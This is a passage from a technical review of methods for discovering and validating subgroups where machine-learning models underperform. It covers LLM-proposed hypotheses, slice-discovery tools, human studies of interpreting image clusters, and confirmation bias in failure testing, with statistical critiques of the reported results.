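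The researchers tested LADDER on three collections of everyday photographs and three of medical images. On the medical images, its precision-at-10 was about 50% higher than that of Domino and FACTS, another clustering method. But LADDER can only propose what the text mentions. The researchers had no suitable reports for the mammograms, so they used template sentences covering about ten findings. These included calcification, the shortcut they expected the model to use, so GPT-4o was very unlikely to miss it.

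GPT-4o also read the technical records stored with the mammograms. Accuracy differed by 10 points depending on whether a file used low numbers for white or for black. A radiologist would be unlikely to suspect this from the images. The records already contained the setting, so no model was needed to predict which images belonged to the group.

### HiBug2 fills in the missing columns

In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) create the attribute columns that an image dataset lacks, then search the resulting table. They show a GPT model pairs of images and ask how they differ and what might make the task hard, such as traits that two similar kinds of bear could share. They use the answers to define columns for the main object, the background and the whole image. GPT then fills in every column for every image.

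The search works much like DivExplorer's, with a minimum group size of ten images. For groups with four conditions, this was about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

The method returns far too many groups for anyone to read. Chen and colleagues counted a group as a failure if the model scored at least 20 points below its overall average. Using three conditions per group, they found 1,086 failing groups in a classifier of five kinds of bear and 11,357 in a small model that locates people's limbs.

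Many of these could be due to chance. Suppose a model is right about 78% of images, and a group of ten is no harder than the rest. About 5% of the time, the model will still get at least half of the ten wrong, which is enough to count as a failure. With 72 columns, the most the researchers tried, there are 59,640 ways to choose three, and each allows several combinations of values.

Chen and colleagues' argument that a few wrong values hardly change a group's average holds for large groups, but in a group of ten, two wrongly sorted images can move the average by 20 points.

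A retraining experiment showed that the list as a whole does contain real weaknesses. Adding 500 images from the worst groups raised the image classifier's accuracy on separate test data from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. GPT could also guess some weaknesses without any information about the tested model. When it was asked to combine the existing columns into groups likely to cause trouble, performance on those groups was 18% to 27% below average across three tasks.

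### One hypothesis from proposal to repair

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), first posted as SliceLens, tests object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise. It keeps each hypothesis as a whole phrase, such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person", because such a phrase is hard to build from separate columns. One column can record that the object is a bicycle and another that something hides it, but the two together leave out what is hiding it.

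The phrases come from two sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, takes a short description of the task and lists situations in which a detector might miss a bicycle or mistake something else for one. A second model, which takes images as input, describes individual objects in the dataset, and a language model then turns traits that recur in these descriptions, such as "hidden by a person", into more phrases.

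To decide whether a bicycle fits the phrase, the system gives the picture, the bicycle's coordinates and the phrase to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images. The prompt asks for "yes" or "no", and the system turns the model's raw scores for the two words into a match between 0 and 1:

match = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the raw scores are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match is 0.88.

The system next checks whether errors become more common as the match gets stronger. It keeps the bicycles with a match above 0.5, sorts them and slides a window along the list. In each window, it fits a straight line to the matches and the errors. The hypothesis passes if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for every 0.1 added to the match.

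The bicycle hypothesis passed because eight of the ten bicycles that best matched the phrase came from a group that experts had separately defined. This group contained 335 bicycles seen from the front or back with someone riding or pushing them.

The team then used the phrase to improve a detector. They scored the bicycles in a set of training photographs and retrained the detector with extra weight on the kinds of object and picture it handled worst. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on every photograph with a bicycle. But the ordinary retraining used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) only a fifth as large, which may explain much of the difference. The precision figures cover all bicycles, so they don't show whether the detector got better at detecting partly hidden ones.

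The hypothesis "dumpsters that look like a truck" passed, while "very distant cars" failed because its errors followed no consistent trend. Zhang and colleagues called "cars severely hidden by trees" inconclusive because it had too few examples. Separating failed from inconclusive hypotheses is more informative than SMART's single verdict of "not supported".

### Is a rising slope a good test?

Picking the steepest of many slopes tends to overstate the true effect (the winner's curse), especially if the windows are small. The researchers mention five objects as a possible minimum. If five bicycles have matches of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector misses only the last, that single error produces a slope of 20, a hundred times the threshold. The researchers probably used wider windows, since the only slope they report for a hypothesis, one about partly hidden faces, is 1.32.

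The test also doesn't compare the group's error rate with that of other bicycles. If the detector missed half of all clearly hidden bicycles regardless of match strength, the slope would be flat and the hypothesis could fail. But a group whose error rate rose from 1% to 15% as the match got stronger could pass, even if the detector missed 20% of bicycles overall. An auditor would also need to measure the difference in error rate between the group and other bicycles.

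In the experiments, the choice of test made little difference. On a measure that combines how many real failures a method keeps and how many false ones it removes, the slope test scored on average 3.7% higher than a simple cut-off on the error rate. A rank correlation with a significance test did about as well as the slope (0.78 against 0.77), and its results were stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The rank correlation is probably the safer choice, because its p-values can be corrected for the number of hypotheses.

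### Sorting matters more than writing

To compare methods, the team built a benchmark from about 12,000 photographs. Three researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 groups for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking which objects belonged. The results for detection were:

| Method | Groups returned | Precision-at-10 | Returned groups that match an expert's | Experts' groups found |
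|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 0.73 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 0.63 | 36% | 71% |

An adapted version of FACTS reached a precision-at-10 of only 0.28. The last two columns are less reliable because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses, also judged whether the descriptions matched. Even so, a shorter list that covers more of the experts' groups is a clear improvement.

A wrong explanation can also score high on precision-at-10. For the experts' group "person in the car missed", GH-ESD's best match was "out of focus person", with nine of the ten objects correct. In a similar test of models that trace outlines, "airplanes with custom paint jobs" scored 0.9 for a group of partly hidden airplanes. All errors outside the experts' groups had been erased from the benchmark, so almost any phrase about airplanes may have led to the right errors, which would be less likely on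 real data.

Changing the model that wrote the hypotheses hardly mattered. On a collection of photographs with planted correlations, precision-at-10 was 0.69 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changing the model that decided which images belonged mattered much more:

| Model deciding membership | Precision-at-10 | Time per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (compares embeddings) | 0.51 | 0.1 seconds |
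| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 5 minutes |

The form of the question also affected precision. On part of the benchmark, average precision was 0.47 with yes/no scores, 0.23 when the model was asked for a number, and 0.18 when it could answer "not sure". An auditor with limited time should therefore use it to check the sorting. The check should cover more than the ten best matches, because the performance gap depends on every member of the group, and GH-ESD's precision had fallen to 0.66 by the twentieth match.

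### A few labels from a person

Failures of language models can be just as hard to record as a column in a table. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, although Paris is slightly further north. Perhaps the model treats colder places as more northerly. To test that, someone has to decide which other questions belong to the same group.

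The researchers have a person label a few examples and train a small classifier to sort the rest. An algorithm then chooses which examples to label next, a method called *active learning*. The most successful strategies chose the examples for which the classifier's predictions were least certain, because those labels are the most informative.

They tried this on online comments that people had already sorted into groups, such as comments about women, about Christians, or that readers reacted to with "disagree". Their classifiers used the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For several groups, using 2% to 10% of the labels gave nearly the same accuracy as using all of them. The best classifier for "disagree" used 250 of 12,504 labels and sorted 85.8% of the test comments correctly.

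A few hundred labels were enough for the comments about women or Christians, which tend to share certain words. With fewer than 1,000 labels, the simpler classifiers improved little for the "disagree" and "sad" groups. The 85.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how common the group is. If 80% of comments fell outside it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. The figure is also probably a little too high, because it was the best test result from many configurations.

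All these groups were known beforehand, so the experiment shows how to check the rest of a dataset for a suspected failure, but not how to form the suspicion. This is still useful because an auditor who has noticed two strange errors usually wants to know whether there are more.

### Sorting a benchmark by skill

*EvalTree* (2025) sorts a benchmark's questions by the skill they test. A language model first describes the skill each question needs. The system turns these descriptions into embeddings and clusters them repeatedly, which produces a tree with all the questions at the top and single questions at the bottom. A language model then names each branch by summarising the skills below it. The auditor measures the tested model's performance on every branch only after the branches have been named.

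*EvalTree* has a statistical advantage over Domino because it forms its groups without looking at the errors. Each branch can therefore serve as a hypothesis fixed in advance, and the same tree works for any number of models. The auditor still has to correct for the number of branches. A tree for 1,000 questions can have up to 999 branching points, many with only a handful of questions below them. The groups also depend on the language model describing each skill correctly, and they can't include a skill that the benchmark doesn't test.

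### Writing new questions

A program can avoid that last limit by writing its own questions. Much of this work began with AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in 2022. A language model suggests new tests similar to those a person has collected, and the program runs them on the model under test. The person keeps the valid ones that expose failures, and the language model uses those to suggest more. AdaVision applied the idea to images in 2023, but it retrieves existing pictures instead of making new ones.

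Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, leave the person out of the loop. Their system starts with questions from a benchmark and grows a tree of new ones. At each step it either moves to a topic it has not covered or writes a variation on an earlier question. It chooses where to continue using a formula that game-playing programs also use:

priority = failure rate so far + β × √(ln(tries at the branch above) / tries here)

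The second part favours branches that the system has rarely tried. Suppose β is 1, one branch has produced 6 failures in 10 tries, another has produced 1 in 2, and their parent branch has 12 tries. Their priorities are about 1.10 and 1.61, so the system continues with the second branch, although its failure rate is lower.

In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, using web search and Python to check the reference answers. It also marked the tested models' responses and described what went wrong in each failure. The system clustered the failures by both question and description, so that two failures on the same topic but with different causes could be put in different clusters. A language model named each cluster by comparing typical failures with similar questions that the tested model had answered correctly, which helps it describe the limits of the failure.

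Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks, and error rates ranged from 31% to 90%. On Llama 3.1 8B, their system produced error rates of 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for an earlier method, AutoDetect. It also found 19 clusters of failures for that model, while the failures on the existing benchmark questions formed only four.

The clusters are a good source of hypotheses, but they contain only failures. A cluster about hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy, shows that GPT-5.2 got several such questions wrong, but not how many it would get right. To test whether the model is weak on the topic, an auditor would have to write new questions about it and count the right and wrong answers. For the five models with reported figures, between 32% and 51% of the generated cases fitted no cluster.

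### Why generated tests don't estimate everyday error rates

A search for failures will include a much larger share of hard questions than users ask, so its error rate doesn't measure how often users see errors. Suppose a model fails on 80% of one kind of question and 5% of the rest, and that kind makes up 1% of what users ask. Users will see an error rate of about 5.8%. If half the questions in the search are of the hard kind, the search's error rate will be 42.5%.

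The result also depends on which model writes the questions. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on four benchmarks with two other question writers and found these average error rates:

| Model under test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes | Llama 3.3 70B writes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Gemini did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on Claude's questions and ten points worse on Llama's. The weaker question writer produced the higher error rates, perhaps because more of its questions or reference answers were faulty.

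Even a good writer produces some faulty questions, and these can inflate a model's error rate. People who checked a sample of the generated questions judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. If a strong model correctly answers the other 6% of questions, the system will count those answers as failures. GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 29% in a comparison of model generations, so wrong reference answers could account for about a fifth of its apparent failures.

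A fixed dataset avoids some of these problems. Every model answers the same questions, and if those are a random sample of what users ask, a model's error rate on them estimates its error rate in use. But the dataset may contain few or no examples of a rare failure, and a method such as JANUS needs a much larger dataset to confirm a gap in a small group. An auditor who can write new questions can add as many to the group as the test requires.

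The two approaches therefore work well together, since a search can suggest the hypothesis and fresh questions written from its description can measure how often the model fails on that kind of question. To estimate how often users meet the failure, the auditor also needs to sort a sample of real questions to find what share are of that kind. If the true share is 1% and a model does the sorting, classifying correctly 95% of the questions of that kind and 95% of the rest, the estimated share will be about 6%.

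## Do people draw correct conclusions from the groups they are shown?

A clustering method such as PlaneSpot returns a set of images, and a person has to work out what the images have in common. Researchers often judged these sets by whether someone, sometimes an inventor of the method, could find a description that fitted most of the images. They rarely checked whether the model also did badly on other images that fitted the description. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a controlled study.

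### Fifteen people and sixty sets of images

The team trained a model to recognise objects in COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They planted no failures, so any weakness was natural. They used 60 sets of images, 12 for each object. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four sets on which the model did badly, and the other four were drawn at random from the model's errors, to imitate someone who looks through mistakes in no particular order.

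The 15 participants were computer science students who had studied or worked with machine learning. Each saw 12 sets, four from each source, without knowing which source a set came from. Each set contained 20 photographs, with the model's misses outlined in red. For each set, participants described one group on which the model underperforms, marked the photographs that fitted the description, and rated how hard the set was to describe. Three people saw each set, and the participants wrote 180 hypotheses in total.

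To check a hypothesis, the researchers had CLIP rank the photographs of that object by how well they fitted the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, without knowing where the hypothesis came from or whether the model had been right. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the 100 photographs that best fitted the object's name alone. They dropped 44 hypotheses because they couldn't find 15 matching images for each, which left 136.

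### About half were right

Of the 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. The difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007), but the differences between PlaneSpot and random errors (p = 0.38) and between Domino and PlaneSpot (p = 0.06) were not.

Domino helped, but about one in four of the conclusions people drew from it named a group on which the model was not clearly worse. Even without any clustering, people shown random errors found a real weakness 35% of the time.

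The p-value for Domino is probably too small. The test treats the hypotheses as independent, although three people described each set and each source supplied only 20 sets.

### A clear pattern can still mislead

Participants found the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than sets of random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the 20 images on average (about 13, compared with about 9). But among the hypotheses from the two algorithms, the number of matching images had almost no relation to whether the hypothesis was correct (a correlation of 0.06) or to the size of the gap (0.08). When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from the two algorithms.

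As Plumb and colleagues had pointed out, a method that selects for errors can make a whole group look worse than it is. An invented example shows why a clear pattern gives the viewer no warning of this. Suppose 1,000 photographs contain a giraffe, and 200 of these also contain a zebra. The model misses 10% of the giraffes whether or not there is a zebra:

| | Photographs | Misses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
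| Giraffe with a zebra | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Giraffe without a zebra | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Set shown to the viewer, all with zebras | 20 | 16 | 80% |

An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors could return the set in the last row. The viewer would conclude that zebras confuse the model, without seeing the other 180 photographs with zebras, 176 of which the model got right. If the model had missed half of the giraffes with zebras, the algorithm could have returned the same kind of set, so the viewer can't tell from the set which case is true.

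Johnson and colleagues propose this explanation but didn't test it directly. Their correlations come from fewer than 90 hypotheses, so a weak link between coherence and correctness remains possible. A rough 95% interval around the correlation of 0.06 runs from about −0.15 to 0.27. The random sets had the fewest matching images and the fewest correct hypotheses, so coherence may help to distinguish a cluster from a random set, though it doesn't help much in choosing between clusters.

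Newer methods still use coherence to make that choice. CB-SLICE, for example, ranks a group higher if the model makes the same kind of mistake throughout the group and the images lie close together in the embedding. Konforti and colleagues added this ranking because reading every group takes too long and some contain only noise. The ranking is a reasonable way to decide which groups to test first.

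### Three viewers often saw different groups

The three people who looked at each set often disagreed about what it showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 sets from Domino and PlaneSpot. For example, they all described one PlaneSpot set as "broccoli on pizza" or something equivalent. For 30% of the sets, they gave three different descriptions.

The count favors the viewers because two descriptions were treated as equivalent if either of two annotators judged that they meant the same thing. Of the 120 possible pairs, 48 met this standard, but both annotators accepted only 26 of those.

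Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. In a pilot, participants wrote descriptions such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal", so the researchers told participants in the main study to name a single group. If an algorithm has merged two failures into one set, two viewers can each name a different failure and both be right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that teams could make use of such differences by discussing several candidate descriptions. But each extra candidate adds to the number of tests.

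Another option is to give people a written description instead of examples. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) tested this with text classifiers and found that people understood systematic errors over 25% better, in relative terms, from written explanations than from clusters of examples. However, a description that is easy to understand can still be wrong about the model.

### How far the percentages can be trusted

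The share of correct hypotheses depends heavily on how the researchers found the matching images. CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views, which are easier for the model. The model detected 88% of the broccoli in the 100 photographs CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% in all the broccoli photographs. By the study's main measure, a group with 65% accuracy would count as a failure, although the model does better on it than on broccoli in general. The researchers chose this comparison because CLIP's preference for easy images should affect both samples. They also tried two alternatives:

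| How the researchers measured the gap | All | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 51% | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Same matching images, compared with all photographs of the object | 37% | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Images that fit the description better than the object's name, compared with all photographs | 68% | 89% | 67% | 48% |

In a small trial with five descriptions, the model was right on 47% of the matching images found by the main search and 30% of those found by the search in the last row. That 17-point difference is nearly as large as the 20 points that define a correct hypothesis. Throughout, the three sources ranked in the same order and coherence showed no link to correctness, so these findings are more reliable than any single percentage.

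The 44 dropped hypotheses describe groups that were rare or hard to retrieve, and rare groups are often the ones an auditor most wants to find. Their omission is less worrying because Domino still led by a wide margin with the search in the last row, which kept 160 of the 180 hypotheses.

It's harder to say how well the results apply to other people and other data. A radiologist looking at chest X-rays might recognise what the images share better than a student looking at photographs of skis, and would know which differences matter. But medical images vary in ways that even experts can't easily name, and expertise wouldn't reveal the cases that an algorithm had left out.

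### Testing a description at once

Several participants wanted to see more images before committing, and one wanted to know "how good my label" was. Johnson and colleagues propose tools that let people test a hypothesis immediately, before a company spends money fixing a problem that may not exist.

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) presents Deblinder, a tool that starts from the public's descriptions of a model's mistakes. Ten practitioners used it on a model that detects eyeglasses, and seven suspected that the model missed glasses with thin, clear or no rims. Deblinder lets users check such a suspicion in two ways. They can search the web for new pictures of people with clear glasses and run the model on them, or they can darken the frames in a picture the model got wrong and see whether its answer changes. The second check also tests whether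 the clear frames caused the failure or whether something else did, such as the people in the reports wearing their glasses low on the nose.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that retrieves images matching a user's description from a collection of five billion. The user marks the images on which the model fails and gets more images similar to those failures. A language model also suggests new groups to try. In a study with 40 people, participants found nearly twice as many failures with these features as with a plain search. Twelve participants found at least two failing groups with these features, compared with one using the plain search.

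Gao and colleagues then checked the groups on new images. On average, a very accurate image classifier failed on 28% of the images that matched AdaVision's descriptions. For groups found by Domino and captioned by a program, it failed on 7% to 9%, less than its 11% on ordinary test images. The Domino figures leave out captions that made no sense, such as "a photo of setup by banana", or that didn't mention the right object. These made up 33% or 62% of the captions, depending on the captioning program.

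This looks much worse for Domino than the 73% in the human study, but the experiments differed in more than who wrote the descriptions. The classifier made few errors, so Domino had little to cluster. AdaVision's users had also searched the collection that the new images came from, although Gao and colleagues excluded images the users had already seen.

### A quick check can repeat the mistake

A test gives the right answer only if it includes the cases the model got right. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) cite the 2023 study as a reason for building *VISLIX*, a tool that lets users test hypotheses about object detectors. Six specialists in driver-assistance systems tried it. One noticed some snowy pictures, typed "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted a slider until the group contained 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. *VISLIX* reported that 38% of the detections in this group were correct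 and that the detector had found 27% of the cars. Both figures were about 80% across all the validation images, according to the published counts.

The percentages imply that the group contained only three correct detections. The tool generates written explanations only for errors. It searches these explanations, then adds correct detections that lie close in the embedding to the errors it finds. A picture of a car in snow that the detector recognised easily is left out if it lies a little further away. Snow may well be a problem for this detector, but a check that starts from the errors can make almost any group appear to have a high error rate.

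Zhang and colleagues' interface for GH-ESD is safer in this respect, because it measures how well each object fits the user's phrase whether or not the detector found it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar tool for text, SemSlicer, in which a language model reads every item in a dataset and decides whether it belongs to the user's group. Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups with known members. The models they examined did significantly worse on seven groups, and SemSlicer identified all seven, with one false alarm.

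SemSlicer managed this even though it often sorted rare groups poorly. For comments that mention gay people, about 0.5% of one dataset, the true gap was 11 points. The gap measured with SemSlicer's labels was 6 points, which was still large enough to detect. Labelling 6,000 comments took at most about 15 minutes and cost less than two dollars per group with the automatic settings.

An immediate check can also show people that they asked the wrong question. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained "he" or "she". The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women. The team ran the tool again with "power imbalance", which took seven minutes, and the researcher agreed with most of the new examples.

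### Showing the exceptions

Johnson and colleagues also suggest that tools should look for counter-examples, since most tools retrieve more images like the ones that prompted the suspicion. *VLSlice* (2023) tests a tool that finds counter-examples, although it studies which images CLIP associates with a phrase, not where a model makes errors. For example, a user might notice that CLIP rates people with glasses as more like a "CEO". The tool can then show similar pictures that CLIP rated the other way, such as women with glasses, and the user realises that the original group contained only men.

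In a study with 22 people, half used this tool and half used a plain sorted list. The tool's users collected more coherent groups, scoring on average about 0.2 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.006). They also missed slightly fewer images that belonged in their groups, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.35). The tool had other features besides counter-examples, so we can't tell from the study how much the counter-examples contributed.

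The counter-examples did help in one case. Many people with the sorted list made a group called "formal wear" that contained only men in suits. A participant with the tool made the same mistake, but renamed the group "men in suits" after looking at the counter-examples, and then searched for women's formal clothes.

The people with the sorted list were nearly as confident as the others (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7), although their groups were much less coherent. Users' opinions are therefore weak evidence that a tool leads to correct conclusions, but researchers often collect them. When Chen and colleagues compared HiBug2 with its predecessor, all four participants preferred the new version on every criterion. The specialists who tried VISLIX also praised it, though two found its explanations superficial. One explanation was that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts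 of a dog, when it had more likely found only part of the dog.

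## Does starting from hypotheses confirm what people already believed?

Suppose a tester suspects that a model does badly on elderly patients, checks, and finds a gap. If the test was sound, the weakness is real. But the tester may also become more confident in beliefs the test did not check, such as their explanation for the gap or their assumption that no other group does worse. *Confirmation bias* is the habit of seeking evidence that agrees with what one already believes. In failure testing, it can influence which groups people propose, how they define each group, when they stop testing and how they explain the result. Data can correct some of these choices much better than others.

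### Blaming the wrong group

Language models learn from text that contains plenty of stereotypes, so a system that asks one for suspicions could blame the wrong people. Rauba and colleagues tested their system, SMART, for this on simulated data about reoffending, with columns for gender, race, age, income and education. They replaced a share of a model's predictions for one ethnic group with random ones and recorded which group SMART ranked worst:

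| Predictions replaced | White group spoiled: SMART blames white / black | Black group spoiled: SMART blames black / white |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% / 15% | 78% / 16% |
| 2% | 88% / 8% | 87% / 10% |
| 5% | 98% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| 50% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

SMART did well on such small faults. If the random predictions were like coin flips, replacing 1% of a group's predictions with them would lower its accuracy by at most half a point. SMART picked the wrong group about equally often in either direction (15% and 16%), which is hard to reconcile with a strong bias against one group.

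But the language model had little chance to bias the result. With only five columns, it was almost certain to suggest race. In the full version of SMART, a program then uses the data to decide how to divide the column, so the choice between white and black people probably came from the data rather than the language model.

SMART can use data to reject a wrong hypothesis, but it can't find a failing group that the language model never proposed. More patients make the test more sensitive, but if the language model names the failing group in, say, 40% of audits, SMART will find it in at most 40%, even with unlimited data. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee unbiased hypotheses, and suggest that an expert read SMART's reports to look for groups it missed. This helps if the expert thinks of groups that the language model doesn't.

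### Narrow lists

Some of the beliefs behind the hypotheses come from whoever writes the prompt. SMART's standard prompt asks for groups with worse predictions "because of societal bias in the dataset, insufficient data" or other reasons. In the Open University example, the language model listed disadvantaged students first. It didn't mention how many credits a student was taking, although this ranged from 30 to 655. Its hypotheses may be right, but the list doesn't show how many of them came from the prompt's wording.

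Asking for more hypotheses may not widen the list much. *HypoSpace* (2025) gave language models problems with many valid answers, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 60% to 70% of them. The models mostly repeated valid hypotheses instead of proposing invalid ones. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) found that roughly 150 proposed solutions to research problems drew on only seven or eight fields. Telling the model to look in other fields didn't help much, but asking it to reason by analogy did. Neither study is about failing subgroups, but if models repeat themselves in the same way there, an auditor would get many versions of the same hypothesis.

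Human testers also tend to look close to the problems they have already found, according to *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023). The paper presents a tool called Weaver to counter this. The tester types in a topic, such as "online toxicity", and a language model answers 25 kinds of question about it, such as what types there are and how people do it. One answer is "spreading misinformation", which a tester who has been thinking about racist insults might overlook. Weaver first shows about ten ideas, chosen to be relevant to the topic but different from one another.

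Twenty graduate students tested ChatGPT on deciding whether a text supports or opposes feminism, or action on climate change. Each student tested one topic with Weaver and the other without it. They had AdaTest, which suggests new test sentences, for both. With Weaver, they listed 57.6% more ideas worth testing, and these covered 47.7% more clusters of related ideas. Without it, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already covered.

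However, the wider lists didn't help the students find more failures. Each found about 11 failing cases with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect a difference to appear in sessions longer than the study's 30 minutes, when people without the tool run out of ideas. The students may also have listed more ideas with Weaver partly because selecting a suggestion is easier than thinking of one.

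Weaver also introduced bias of its own. Students using it explored violence much more often, but rarely explored science and engineering, which students without it did think of. Its suggestions also tended to omit combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. This matters for failure testing because a model can do reasonably well on each of two broad groups and badly where they overlap. It is therefore sensible for people to write down their own suspicions before looking at the suggestions.

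### Choosing the next test

A tester can also go wrong after making a good guess, by trying only cases that fit it. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each one fitted. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. The rule was that the numbers increase, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was too narrow. Only six of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. Unlike the others, those six had mostly tried sets that broke their own guess.

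Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a similar game to eleven language models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. All of them preferred tests that fitted their guess. For every ten such tests, they tried between one and seven that didn't fit. Two kinds of instruction reduced this preference. One told the model to reverse some property of its last example, and the other had it keep track of two rules, one for sets that fit and one for sets that don't. The average success rate rose from 42% to 56%.

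That average covers only the six versions with extended reasoning. For the other five, the published results average 19% without the instructions, 25% with the first and 13% with the second. The instructions are easy to try, but they may not help a model without extended reasoning. Confirmation bias also can't be the whole explanation, because turning on extended reasoning made the Qwen3 models more successful even though they tried a smaller share of tests that didn't fit their guess.

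*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) measured how often a model's tests in a rule-discovery game refuted its wrong guess. The rate ranged from 18.0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59.2% for GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-5.2 Chat at 49.5%. Models that favoured tests that fit their guess refuted wrong guesses much less often.

Jhaveri and colleagues note that testing cases that fit a guess can refute it if the guess is broader than the truth. Suppose a tester thinks a model misses all eyeglasses, but it misses only those with clear frames. Testing more glasses will soon turn up a pair that the model detects. But if the tester suspects only clear frames and the model misses every kind, the tester has to try dark frames to discover that the guess is too narrow, because testing more clear frames will never show it.

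A calculation on a whole dataset avoids much of the confirmation bias that can arise when people choose cases as they go, because it compares everyone in the group with everyone else. When people do choose the cases, the counter-examples that Johnson and colleagues propose can help, especially if they include cases inside the suspected group that the model gets right as well as similar cases just outside it that the model gets wrong.

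### Testing the group doesn't test the reason

SMART gives a reason for each hypothesis but tests only whether the model does worse on the group, not whether the reason is correct. In its healthcare example, the reason for expecting the model to do worse on elderly patients was that they tend to have other illnesses. The data supported the hypothesis about elderly patients, with a gap of 19.4 points, but not the separate hypothesis about patients with several illnesses, where the gap was only 2.7 points.

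This looks like evidence against the reason, and a little algebra shows why. If other illnesses caused the errors and age itself made no difference, then:

gap by age = gap by illness × (share of older patients with several illnesses − share of younger patients with several illnesses)

The difference in brackets can't be more than 1, so the gap by illness should be at least as large as the gap by age. In SMART's example, the gap by illness was much smaller. But the group with several illnesses may have been tiny, and if so, its true gap could easily be larger than 20 points. The rule also counts illnesses without measuring how serious they are. So we can't tell from this example whether the reason is right.

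A sample report from Rauba and colleagues provides better evidence. It covers 4,915 prostate cancer patients over 75, for whom the model was about 5 points less accurate. One of the reasons given was again that older patients have more illnesses. This time the group with more than two illnesses had 574 patients, and the model was almost as accurate for them as for everyone else (p = 0.94). With a group of that size, a gap of more than about four points would probably have shown up, so the number of illnesses probably doesn't explain the gap by age.

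A language model wrote the summary at the end of the report. The summary still lists patients with more than two illnesses as a weakness and recommends extra validation or a different model for them, even though a test had gone against that original suspicion.

To test the reason directly, an auditor can compare older and younger patients who have the same number of illnesses. The invented figures below describe two hospitals with 2,000 patients each:

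| | Younger, few illnesses | Younger, several illnesses | Older, few illnesses | Older, several illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at each hospital | 900 | 100 | 400 | 600 |
| Error rate at hospital A | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Error rate at hospital B | 12% | 12% | 22% | 22% |

At both hospitals, the model is wrong about 12% of younger patients and 22% of older ones, so a test of the hypothesis "the model underperforms on older patients" gives the same result at each. At hospital A, the gap disappears when the auditor compares patients with similar numbers of illnesses. At hospital B, the gap stays at 10 points in the same comparison, so the number of illnesses can't explain it.

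Testing "patients with several illnesses" as a separate hypothesis wouldn't have been enough. At hospital B, the error rate is 20.6% for those patients and 15.1% for the others, but only because a larger share of them are old. The test would have confirmed that the model fails more often on patients with several illnesses, even though their illnesses aren't the reason.

Many reasons can't be tested in this way. In the Open University example, all five reasons depended on something the dataset might not record adequately. Plausible reasons are also easy to find for opposite hypotheses. In one prostate cancer example, GPT-4 suggested that the model might do worse on younger patients because there might be too little data on them, while GPT-3.5 suggested that it might do worse on those over 80 because of their other illnesses. An auditor who reads only the reason for the group that turned out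 worse will probably find it convincing.

### A gap in the unexpected direction

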